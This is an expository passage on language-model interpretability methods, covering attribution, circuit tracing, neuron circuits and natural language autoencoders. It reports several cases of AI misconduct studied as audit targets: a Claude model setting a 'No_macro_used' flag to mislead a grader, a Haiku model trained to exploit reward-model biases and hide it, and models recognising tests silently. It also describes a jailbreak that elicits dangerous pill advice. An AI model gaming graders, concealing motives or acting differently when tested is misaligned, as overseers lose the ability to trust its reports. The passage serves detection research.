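Decision trees learn this kind of structure well. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, trains a large set of small decision trees to predict the outputs, and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees without running the model again. About 200 coefficients preserve nearly all of the trees' accuracy. On the reviews and captions, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. The trees did poorly in simulations where large groups mattered but their subsets didn't.

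In their main comparison, Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for an input of $n = 100$ parts. This number grows slightly faster than the length of the input, while the number SPEX uses grows only with the logarithm of the length. The tenfold saving may therefore shrink on inputs longer than the 512 words they tested.

Thies and colleagues' ProxySHAP also uses decision trees but extracts the scores from them much faster. Across 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX. Measuring error required the exact scores, which limited language-model inputs to at most 25 parts, so the result is weaker evidence about prompts with hundreds of words.

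### The price of explaining one answer

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, each token counts as one part, and the model costs $1 per million tokens. Processing the prompt once would cost a tenth of a cent. SPEX's 43,008 runs would cost about $43, and ProxySPEX's smallest budget, about 20,000 runs, would cost about $20.

Doubling the length of the prompt would slightly more than double the cost of SPEX, because each run would be twice as long and SPEX would need a few more runs. The cost of ProxySPEX would rise to about 4.4 times its original level, because it would also need more than twice as many runs. Dividing the prompt into larger parts greatly reduces the cost. If the 1,000 tokens form 50 sentences, scoring whole sentences lowers ProxySPEX's smallest budget to 564 runs, or 56 cents, but the scores no longer show which words in a sentence mattered.

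The number of neurons in a model affects the cost of explaining an answer only by changing the cost of each run. Qwen3-30B-A3B has far more neurons than Qwen3-8B but uses fewer on each token, so explaining one of its answers should cost less. But at $20 per answer, explaining a million answers would cost $20 million, so these methods are better for investigating particular answers than for routine monitoring.

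### Testing the scores

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. Its scores must predict the effect of changing the input, and the changes must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training data. The paper argues that gradient methods fail the first condition and masking methods fail the second. Masking replaces words with placeholders, and a model rarely trained on such text may respond to the placeholders as well as to the missing words.

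Attribution is also harder for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. If the model copies a name from the prompt into its reasoning, the final answer may depend on the copy, and the original word gets too little credit. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces the influence back through the generated text. This made five existing methods more faithful in every test on two datasets, by an average of 11 percent, and by an average of 16 percent on mathematics problems.

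In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) score the reasoning steps themselves. Their method treats the model as a black box, as SPEX does, but the number of runs it needs grows only in proportion to the number of steps. On four reasoning models and five datasets, the method was more faithful than the alternatives they tested.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for reasoning models that needs much less compute. It runs the model once on the real prompt and once with the chosen words masked, then uses a single backward pass to divide the difference in output among those words. Ordinary gradients can't divide it correctly. If an internal value rises from 1 to 3 and the next step squares it, the result rises by 8, but using the gradient at 3 gives a rise of 12. DeltaTrace uses the average slope between the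 two runs, which gives exactly 8.

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B with 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. They masked the highest-scoring words first and measured how quickly the model's probability for its original response fell. DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks. The test favours DeltaTrace somewhat, because DeltaTrace calculates its scores with the same placeholder that the test uses for masking.

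A more independent test checks whether the highest-scoring tokens are in the sentences that contain the answer. When the model had to find two values in a long text, the top-scoring 10 percent of tokens included 78 percent of the relevant ones. When it had to find the values for eight keys, the top 10 percent included only 14 percent of the relevant tokens, barely above the 10 percent expected by chance. The best earlier method found 8 percent. Some of the drop may come from the 10 percent limit, which may be too small to include all the evidence for eight keys.

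### Knowing which words mattered but not why

Even a faithful score doesn't show what the model did with a word. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92 percent of the time. According to SPEX, the two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed it towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the original puzzle too well. That is plausible, but the scores would look much the same if the model had misread "away".

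In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often attribution helps explain real mistakes. They collected failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks, including agent tasks averaging about 12,000 tokens, and used attribution to examine why the model preferred a wrong token to a right one. They could use only cases where replacing that one token corrected the failure, which left 17 percent of the agent failures and 41 percent of the mathematics failures.

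In most of the usable agent, coding and instruction-following cases, the researchers could see a likely cause in the scores. One model used a comma after being told not to, and the scores showed that the word "commas" in its instructions had hardly counted against using one. But many of the mathematics errors remained unexplained, even when the researchers traced the scores through the model's layers. In one, a model estimating $1.0175^{20}$ wrote 1.4 followed by a 0 instead of a 1. All the numbers it needed were in the text, so the error lay in the calculation. Tan and colleagues think that explaining it may require tracing individual neurons.

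## Tracing an answer through internal units

To explain an error like the wrong digit in $1.0175^{20}$, researchers need to know what the model did between receiving the numbers and producing the token. They use circuit tracing to try to find this out. For one output token, they work out which internal units were active and how strongly each one affected the others and the output. They draw the result as an attribution graph, with units as nodes and effects as arrows. Each graph covers only one token, so every new token needs its own.

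Anthropic published the best-known version in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small commercial model.

### Replacing the feed-forward layers

A sparse autoencoder describes a list of activations but not how a layer turned one list into another. A transcoder does describe this. It receives the same input as a feed-forward layer, and researchers train it to produce the same output using a few active features from a large dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones:

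$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the approximation of the layer's output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero.

Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer, but the original model may actually use the longer chain. The ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other, an interaction the cross-layer graph leaves out.

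When researchers replace every feed-forward layer with the transcoder's imitation, small errors accumulate from layer to layer. In a test on an 18-layer research model with a transcoder of 10 million features, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's about 50 percent of the time. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. The 50 percent figure doesn't apply to Haiku, whose largest transcoder had 30 million features but a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the research model.

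### From active features to a graph

To study a single prompt, researchers correct the replacement model so that its output exactly matches the original's. At each layer and token, they add an error node containing whatever the transcoder missed. They also record how much weight each attention head gave each position, then hold those weights and the factors that rescale the residual stream fixed. Because these corrections force the outputs to match, the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

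With these parts fixed, the effects of features on one another simply add up. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to a target $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, the arrow between them and the target's total input are

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

In a made-up example, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so the arrow between them has a value of 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error node contributes 0.3, the "Austin" feature's total input is 3.5, and "Texas" accounts for 57 percent of it. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so the 0.3 can't be traced further back.

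Haiku's largest transcoder has about 235 active features per token. A ten-token prompt therefore has about 2,350, and the arrows between them can number in the millions. Researchers prune the graph by estimating how much each node influences the output along all paths, including indirect ones. They take the absolute values of the arrows into each node and scale them to sum to one. If $A$ is now the matrix of these scaled arrows, the total influence is

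$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $A$ covers paths of one arrow, $A^2$ paths of two, and so on. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80 percent of the influence on the output. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and all but about one in 500 arrows.

Pruning makes a graph easier to read but reduces its coverage. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that asks for an acronym. They measure coverage as the share of the inputs to important nodes that the remaining features account for, counting pruned nodes as errors.

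| Nodes kept | Inputs accounted for |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 (default) | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out the state first, or have memorized an association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues labelled the features in the graph by hand and grouped similar ones into "supernodes". They found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". "Dallas" features also promoted "Austin" directly, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and the shortcut.

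Since the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested these paths in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it produce words that weren't capitals. The researchers then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The shortcut from Dallas can't explain this answer, so this result is good evidence that the state is a real intermediate step.

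The team also traced how Haiku wrote a second line to rhyme with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the line. The team had assumed it would choose the rhyme when it reached the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found such features in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked the right features or the model may not have planned.

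### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also warn that a safety audit using this method would very likely miss important computations, so finding nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

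Attention causes many of the failures. Because the method fixes the attention weights, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the important step, in which an attention head finds the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to features active on option B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

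In other cases, the transcoder has no suitable features. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, they couldn't trace why the model refused because nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. Mechanisms that depend on a feature being inactive are also hard to find. Haiku activates "can't answer" features by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. Explaining a made-up answer may require finding out why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph shows only active features.

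Feature splitting, in which larger dictionaries learn narrower features, also makes mechanisms harder to follow across prompts. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

Researchers also tested whether the graph's arrows match real effects in the model. Across pairs of features, the influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature on the second. When researchers changed activations in both the replacement model and the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged in subsequent layers, so a short path through a graph is more trustworthy than a long one.

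Later work has started to address the attention problem. By 2026, Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, offered a tool from the research group OpenMOSS that includes attention in the graphs. Anthropic had also released tools in May 2025 that let anyone make graphs for popular open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). According to Neuronpedia, researchers from five organizations replicated and extended the method. Goodfire reproduced it on a simple mechanism but saw signs that different kinds of replacement divide up a computation differently. The one-in-four estimate predates all of this work and reflects one team's judgement of the prompts it tried, so current methods may do better.

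### Tracing neurons without a dictionary

Training the transcoder also takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 210 hours on an H100, a common AI chip. One with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or 3,844 hours. The larger model has 4.5 times the parameters, but its transcoder would take 18 times the compute, partly because the estimate assumes more features and more training text. If training takes six operations per parameter per token, the transcoder for the 9B model would have about 380 billion parameters, roughly 40 times as many as the model.

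Researchers at Transluce avoid this drawback by tracing the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons underrated neurons because they used the output of the feed-forward layer, which mixes the neurons together. Using individual neuron activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

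They also changed how they score each neuron. Their rule, RelP, multiplies a neuron's activation by a modified gradient:

$$\mathrm{RelP}_v(x) = v(x)\, \frac{\partial\, m(M_{replacement}, x)}{\partial v(x)}$$

Here $v(x)$ is the neuron's activation on input $x$, and $m$ is the output score they want to explain. When they have a contrasting prompt, they use the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts instead of $v(x)$. The replacement is the same network with its curves, attention weights and rescaling factors held fixed during the gradient calculation. It needs no training and produces the same output as the original.

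RelP also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two values, to avoid counting the same effect twice. Suppose a neuron multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6. Multiplying each value by its ordinary gradient gives each a score of 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients gives each a score of 3, so the total matches the neuron's output of 6.

Arora and colleagues tested the rule on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using incomplete sentences such as "The athlete that the managers". Their output score $m$ is how much the model prefers the correct verb form to the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, they replace the activations of all other neurons with their averages over a dataset, which is a gentler form of ablation than setting them to zero. They then do the reverse, averaging the circuit's neurons and keeping the rest, written $\bar{C}$:

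$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average value. Suppose the right verb scores 4 points higher than the wrong one in the full model, 0 points higher in the averaged model and 3.8 points higher with the circuit alone. Faithfulness is then 0.95. If the difference is still 0.2 points when the circuit is removed, completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can do the task.

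With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both. With integrated gradients, it had taken somewhat more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features, but RelP closed that gap. RelP also takes one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for integrated gradients in the paper's setup.

These 200 are far fewer than the 286,000 neurons per token that the largest Gemma 3 model needs, but they account only for a choice between two verb forms in simple, repetitive sentences. Like Anthropic's graphs, the circuits also don't explain the choice of attention weights.

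Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features clearly outperformed neurons, but they selected neurons by how active they were. A weakly active neuron can matter a great deal if later layers are sensitive to it. Arora and colleagues at Transluce object that the study omitted the obvious comparison, which is to run the same tracing method on neurons. But they compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, not with Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders, so neither study settles whether neurons or cross-layer transcoders give better graphs.

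For the Dallas question, RelP found 257 important neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups that matched Anthropic's, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. In most of their 50 questions about state capitals, adjusting a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

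Tracing neurons avoids error nodes as well as the training compute, because neurons are the model's own parts. Researchers can also trace each version of a model during training without building a new dictionary for each one. They still need labels, and in this case they could use Transluce's existing set for the model. But Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them.

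### Computing a graph and understanding it

Once a transcoder has been trained, the computation needed to produce a graph grows with the number of active features, because each needs its own backward pass. At 235 features per token, a ten-token prompt takes about 2,350 passes and a 1,000-token prompt about 235,000. Each pass also takes longer on a longer prompt. A program can avoid most of this work by starting from the output and following only the most influential features, so computing power doesn't have to be the main obstacle.

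Human time is harder to reduce. Lindsey and colleagues write that when the method works, a trained researcher may spot a key mechanism within ten minutes but usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture, and testing it can take longer. At that rate, reading a graph for every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Anthropic said in 2025 that scaling to the long chains of reasoning in modern models would require a better method and perhaps help from AI.

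Language models can now do part of this work. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini describe the features in graphs of Gemma 2 2B and sort them into supernodes. The model first groups the 50 most influential features, then assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges duplicates and drops irrelevant groups. This costs about $0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one of about 585. At these prices, annotating one graph per token would cost $50 to $600 for a 1,000-token answer and $50,000 to $600,000 for a million-token agent run.

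The automated groups were compared with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and ten feature descriptions, then picked the feature that belonged to the group. It was right 81 percent of the time for the automated groups and 67 percent for the human ones. When it had to pick out text that activates the group's features, it was right about 82 percent of the time for both. These tests show that the groups make sense to a language model, but not that the features in a group work together. The pipeline also ignores the graph's arrows, layers and token positions when it forms the groups.

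The pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country for 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening it made the answer more likely. In this test, the researchers knew which step to look for. To search for unknown mechanisms, Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were, and reviewed the top ten by hand. They thought two were worth presenting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, so the model may have been planning to name a river.

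The pipeline's labels for arithmetic were too coarse to show the known mechanism. People make similar mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature detected any sum ending in 5, but it detects the addition of a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9. They could correct this because they could check every sum of two numbers below 100. No such complete test exists for features about behaviors such as refusing a request.

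Transluce's *ADAG* uses more information about what each neuron does. For every neuron in a circuit, it calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models write and score descriptions of each group. On eight groups from the Dallas circuit, the automated descriptions predicted inputs about as well as an expert's did (0.77 against 0.78) and predicted effects on the output better (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison somewhat favours the automated descriptions because each was the best-scoring of 20 attempts.

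*ADAG* also examines a jailbreak that gets Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice about taking pills. In the prompt, the user complains about "ridiculous" advice they received. The unmodified model gave harmful answers 28 percent of the time. Doubling the activations of a group of units that responds to the word "ridiculous" raised the rate to 90 percent, and switching that group off lowered it to 12 percent. Switching off a different group, labelled "pills safety redirect", raised the rate from 28 to 88 percent, though about a fifth of the answers became incoherent.

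Other labels from the same experiment would have misled an investigator, who would expect switching off the group labeled "medication safety deflection" to make the model more dangerous. Instead, it reduced harmful answers to zero. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the share of harmful answers to 56 percent. The researchers discovered the groups' effects only by changing the activations and generating 50 new answers for each setting. Both this system and the one by Patel and colleagues follow a fixed sequence of steps, so people still have to decide which of the proposed explanations to test and how.

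## Translating activations into text with natural language autoencoders

Neurons, dictionary features and attribution graph nodes all need labels, and someone then has to work out what the active ones mean together. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that doesn't require labeling individual units. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which uses a copy of a language model trained to write a few short paragraphs about one activation. An activation here is the whole residual stream at one token and one layer. The amount of work no longer depends on the number of neurons in the model, but every token of interest needs a new description.

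### From an activation to words and back

An NLA consists of two models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation, with the activation inserted in place of one token, and writes an explanation. The reconstructor receives only this explanation and has to produce the original activation. It needs only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

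If $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the explanation written by the verbalizer $AV$, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstruction, training minimizes the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)}\left[\|h - AR(z)\|^2\right]$$

The method scales all activations to length 1, so it ignores differences in their size. The reconstructor learns from its errors through gradients. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts to see whether the error falls. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the lowest reconstruction error more likely.

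Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the average squared distance of activations from $\bar h$ is 0.5 and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

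The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, which leaves 20 to 40 percent of the variation unexplained. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's largest feature dictionary predicts that it will leave 21 to 30 percent unexplained, depending on how many features are active. The comparison is rough because the models and the scaling differ, but a few paragraphs of English seem to preserve about as much of an activation as the dictionary does. The FVE doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior depends on the preserved share.

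### Why the text stays readable

The loss would be just as low if the text were a code that only the two models could decode. In early runs that started from plain copies of the model, some verbalizers' text became garbled while the FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that stop at random points and describes what a model would need to consider to predict the next words. The verbalizer then learns to write these descriptions from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This training alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. During the reinforcement learning that follows, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from its starting style.

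To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information is in the text's meaning, not its exact wording. The verbalizer also can't succeed by copying everything the model has read, because explanations are shorter than 500 tokens and many training texts are longer. It does sometimes quote sentences from those texts, and its writing gets worse as training goes on.

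### Activation oracles

An earlier method trains on questions with known answers. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave a language model activations and a question about them, such as whether the text they came from had a positive sentiment. The researchers had the text, so they could check the answer. They trained the model on about a million examples, including questions about a chatbot's instructions, yes-or-no classification tasks and predictions of nearby words. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8B Qwen3 model and 90 for a 70B Llama model.

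The researchers tested the oracles on models that others had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. The word was not in the prompts, so the oracle could not have copied it from the text.

However, oracles often guess wrong and don't indicate when they are unsure. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) also points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case its answer would reveal nothing a person couldn't learn by reading the text.

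The question can also lead an oracle to a plausible but invented answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording the question changed scores by about 10 percent in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented a rationale about memorable brand names. An NLA gets no question, so if its output mentions a topic, that is stronger evidence that the topic was in the activation. But researchers can't direct an NLA to the property they care about.

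### Diagnosing strange behavior in Claude

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Anthropic's researchers ran an NLA on five such transcripts, with responses in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The explanations mentioned each response's language well before the model wrote in it, and mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

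In the Russian case, the prompt contained "vodka", but the explanations mentioned Russian before that word appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's output indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so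 the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

In a more worrying example from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are small reusable pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line that set "No_macro_used" to true. The explanations described this as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model's written output never mentioned a grader.

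It is unclear how much the NLA contributed to these diagnoses. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus only a description of the behavior in each of four case studies from the NLA paper, including the language switching and the rigged tool. The model could guess the cause in each case. Three of these researchers had also worked on the NLA paper. Both the model's guesses and the NLA's explanations still need checking. In the language case, the strongest evidence was the faulty training data.

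### Editing an explanation to change a rhyme

The reconstructor also lets researchers test whether an explanation describes something that affects the output. For this they reused the "grab it" couplet from the earlier work on Haiku. Opus 4.6 normally completes it with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation at the line break before the second line already mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two results:

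$$\Delta = AR(z_{edited}) - AR(z_{original})$$

They then added a scaled version of $\Delta$ to the model's activation at the line break. "Rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

This experiment alone can't rule out that $\Delta$ makes the word "mouse" more likely wherever it is added. In another experiment that avoids this problem, the prompt asked for a random odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting difference to the activation at one token of the instructions. The model gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random direction. Neither "reward" nor "penalty" is a number,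 so the edit must have affected a step before the choice of number. The original behavior was fragile, though, and the researchers found that it did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers can search its written reasoning for signs that it recognized the test, but a model may represent the situation as a test without writing that it is one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA could find such cases in Opus 4.6.

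For each transcript, researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated an explanation for each. A language model then judged whether each explanation referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of a test if at least one of its 50 explanations referred to one. The judge agreed with two researchers on 97 percent of the 186 explanations they graded by hand.

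This measure exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those, the model never voiced awareness in its text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16 percent for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was below 1 percent for real conversations on Claude's website.

No one can directly verify what the model represented, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they added to the model's activations a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they subtracted it. It also fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations whose prompts they rewrote to seem more realistic, though several changes were small enough to be noise.

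The percentages are hard to interpret on their own. The measure flagged two of 50 real transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4 percent as an approximate noise floor. With so few transcripts, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 14 percent, so a result just above 5 percent is weak evidence.

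The rate also depends on how many tokens the researchers read. If a fraction $p$ of tokens gives an explanation that mentions a test, and the tokens are independent, the chance of flagging a transcript after reading $m$ of them is

$$1 - (1 - p)^m$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, reading 50 tokens per transcript flags 5 percent of transcripts, and reading 500 flags 39 percent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not as the probability that a model thinks it is being tested.

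The measure can also miss awareness that the model states outright. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model voiced its suspicion that it was being tested more often than the NLA detected it. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, so a sample of 50 random tokens usually missed the short passage about being tested. Even explanations for tokens right next to that passage didn't mention it.

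### Finding a planted motive

Anthropic had previously trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, so that it could test whether it could uncover the motive with its tools. The training data described an invented University of Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Developers then taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes.

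An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated this model by questioning it and using different sets of tools. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models, not just list the habits.

According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the training data, while those without an NLA won less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any setting. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. The researchers had trained both it and the NLA on generic text that did not mention the invented study.

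The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, but its references to the study probably did not come from its weights alone, regardless of the activation. If they had, another NLA, trained on a later layer, should have produced them too. That NLA's output included some of the model's specific biases but never the general idea. The NLA that worked used activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias.

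This dependence on the layer is a serious limitation in practice because an auditor who doesn't know what to look for won't know which layer to read, and each additional layer needs its own NLA. The agents also failed at least 85 percent of the time without access to training data. When they could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented study, they usually found it quickly and the NLA didn't help.

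*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that NLAs can read information absent from the text. The researchers fine-tuned copies of four open models, each to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", and used the original models' verbalizers unchanged. Where the text was identical across the copies, the explanations named the copy's own concealed word at 12 to 25 percent of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 percent. A verbalizer that only reconstructed the text would have named the same words for every copy.

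In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead gave the verbalizer the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. This recovered the concealed word for most of their models. Such transfer could help interpretability keep pace, because a developer who fine-tunes a model again may not need to train a new NLA.

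### Useful text full of invented details

NLA explanations often contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the text didn't mention. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) report that the Opus 4.6 NLA was accurate on 64 percent of claims about a text's theme, 28 percent of claims about people or other entities, and 24 percent of claims about specific details.

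The rate of these errors stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected it to fall, because removing a true claim from an explanation hurts the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs on three open models and found that the explanations made more unsupported claims and contained more writing defects as the reconstruction improved.

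The paper also checked the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model compared each claim in their explanations with the source text and judged between 76 and 93 percent of the claims unsupported or contradicted. Some of these claims may still be correct, since a true statement about what the open model predicts next need not follow from the text so far. The explanations were still useful, because a language model given only an explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97 to 99 percent of the time.

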